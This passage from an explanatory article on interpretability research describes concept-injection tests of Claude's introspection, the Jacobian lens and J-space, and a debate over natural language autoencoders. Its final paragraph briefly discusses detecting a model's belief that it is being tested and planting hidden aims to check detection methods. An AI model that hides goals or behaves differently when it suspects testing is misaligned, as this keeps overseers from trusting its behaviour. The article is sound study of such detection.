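With 50 randomly selected words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the layer and strength that worked best, so this figure may slightly overstate its ability. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's publicly released models never claimed to notice one. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is far below 20%.

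Lindsey tested whether the pattern made the model more likely to say yes by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Yes answers did not increase. He also changed the original request so that the model could name any concept if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the planted word without claiming to have detected it, but the success rate was still 18%.

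Most attempts failed. When the pattern was weak, the model often failed to detect it, and when it was very strong, the model's replies could stray from the question or become garbled. In one case, the model reported no injected thought after an injection of "ocean", but the concept still affected its reply: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

The successful replies also contained details that nobody could check. Opus 4.1 described some injected concepts as feeling intense or artificially placed, and the wording of the request may have prompted this. A reply can name a concept based on the network's activity and still include an invented description of what the experience was like.

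These results are evidence that the model has some access to its current state, under conditions that never occur in ordinary use. They don't show that the model could report how a concept affected a decision. The success rate may be different for the newer models Anthropic has released since.

### Which contents a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from July 2026, uses a tool called the Jacobian lens to identify which parts of its internal activity a model could report. The researchers calculated how a small change in each layer's activity would affect the words the model might produce then or later, and averaged these effects over a thousand prompts. Averaging separates concepts the model could talk about in many situations from those that happen to lead to a certain word in one text.

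The lens translates the activity at any point into a short list of words. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. The model seems to have been tracking its progress in a form it could have put into words.

The researchers call this part of the network's activity the J-space. It contains only a small fraction of what the network represents, but the model can hold concepts there, report them and reason with them. Anthropic says that when researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it could still converse normally but lost more complex abilities. Fluency, grammar and recall of simple facts mostly don't depend on it.

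This could help explain the results on grammar. If a model chooses between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences using activity outside the J-space, it may have to answer questions about them from general knowledge. The same might apply to Haiku's estimate of "near 92" or to a preference for text in a certain position. These are guesses, because none of the experiments described here tested whether those factors lie outside the J-space. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the network are hard to interpret.

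The lens therefore shows which parts of its current state a model can report. A concept in the J-space may still have played no part in a given decision. To find out, one has to change the concept and check whether the decision changes. The researchers did this in several tasks and found that these concepts did affect the model's reasoning.

They also found an influence in the other direction. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. When they suppressed the concepts that the training had activated, such as "honest", most of the improvement disappeared.

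Training a model to explain its decisions can thus change those decisions. People in the political study similarly moved towards answers they had defended but never given. If a model's explanations become more accurate after training, its decisions may have shifted to fit them. Researchers can check for this by measuring the decisions again after training, as Guo and colleagues did.

### Naming a state without explaining it

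Another method, the natural language autoencoder, describes a model's internal activity without asking the model about itself. It consists of two modified copies of the model. The first turns the activity at one point into a few phrases of English, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from those phrases alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the original.

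Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in 2026. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, report that versions for three Claude models recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity. But they argue that this score measures only whether the phrases identify the right state, not whether they correctly describe what that state does.

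Their example is a description that says an internal state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activity. If so, the second part could be true, false or missing with little effect on the score. Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first helps explain how a model got from Dallas to Austin when asked for the capital.

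Fraser-Taliente's group tested the effect of removing individual claims about the input text from a description. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but removing a false claim on a related subject did more harm than removing one on an unrelated subject. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the right subject, not necessarily truth. The rate of invented claims also stayed flat during training.

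Other experiments by Fraser-Taliente's group also support the descriptions. When a model was about to finish a rhyme, the description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", rebuilt the activity from each version, and added the difference between the two results to the network's activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the description had identified a state that influenced the word choice. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that the evidence comes from changing the network's activity and observing the effect, not from the reconstruction score.

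Their criticism of the score is convincing about what the test can establish, but it doesn't show how often the descriptions are wrong. Fraser-Taliente's group also warned that the descriptions contain made-up content, and recommended looking for recurring themes and checking them by other methods. Used this way, a description can give researchers a good idea of a current state and suggest a cause to test.

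The descriptions that would be most useful are the hardest to check. Researchers can compare a claim about a rhyme with the word the model writes. To test a claim that a model believes it is being tested, they can make the situation more or less realistic and see whether the description changes. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way. Researchers can also plant a hidden aim in a model and see whether the method finds it, but for a model in ordinary use they have no record of the right answer.
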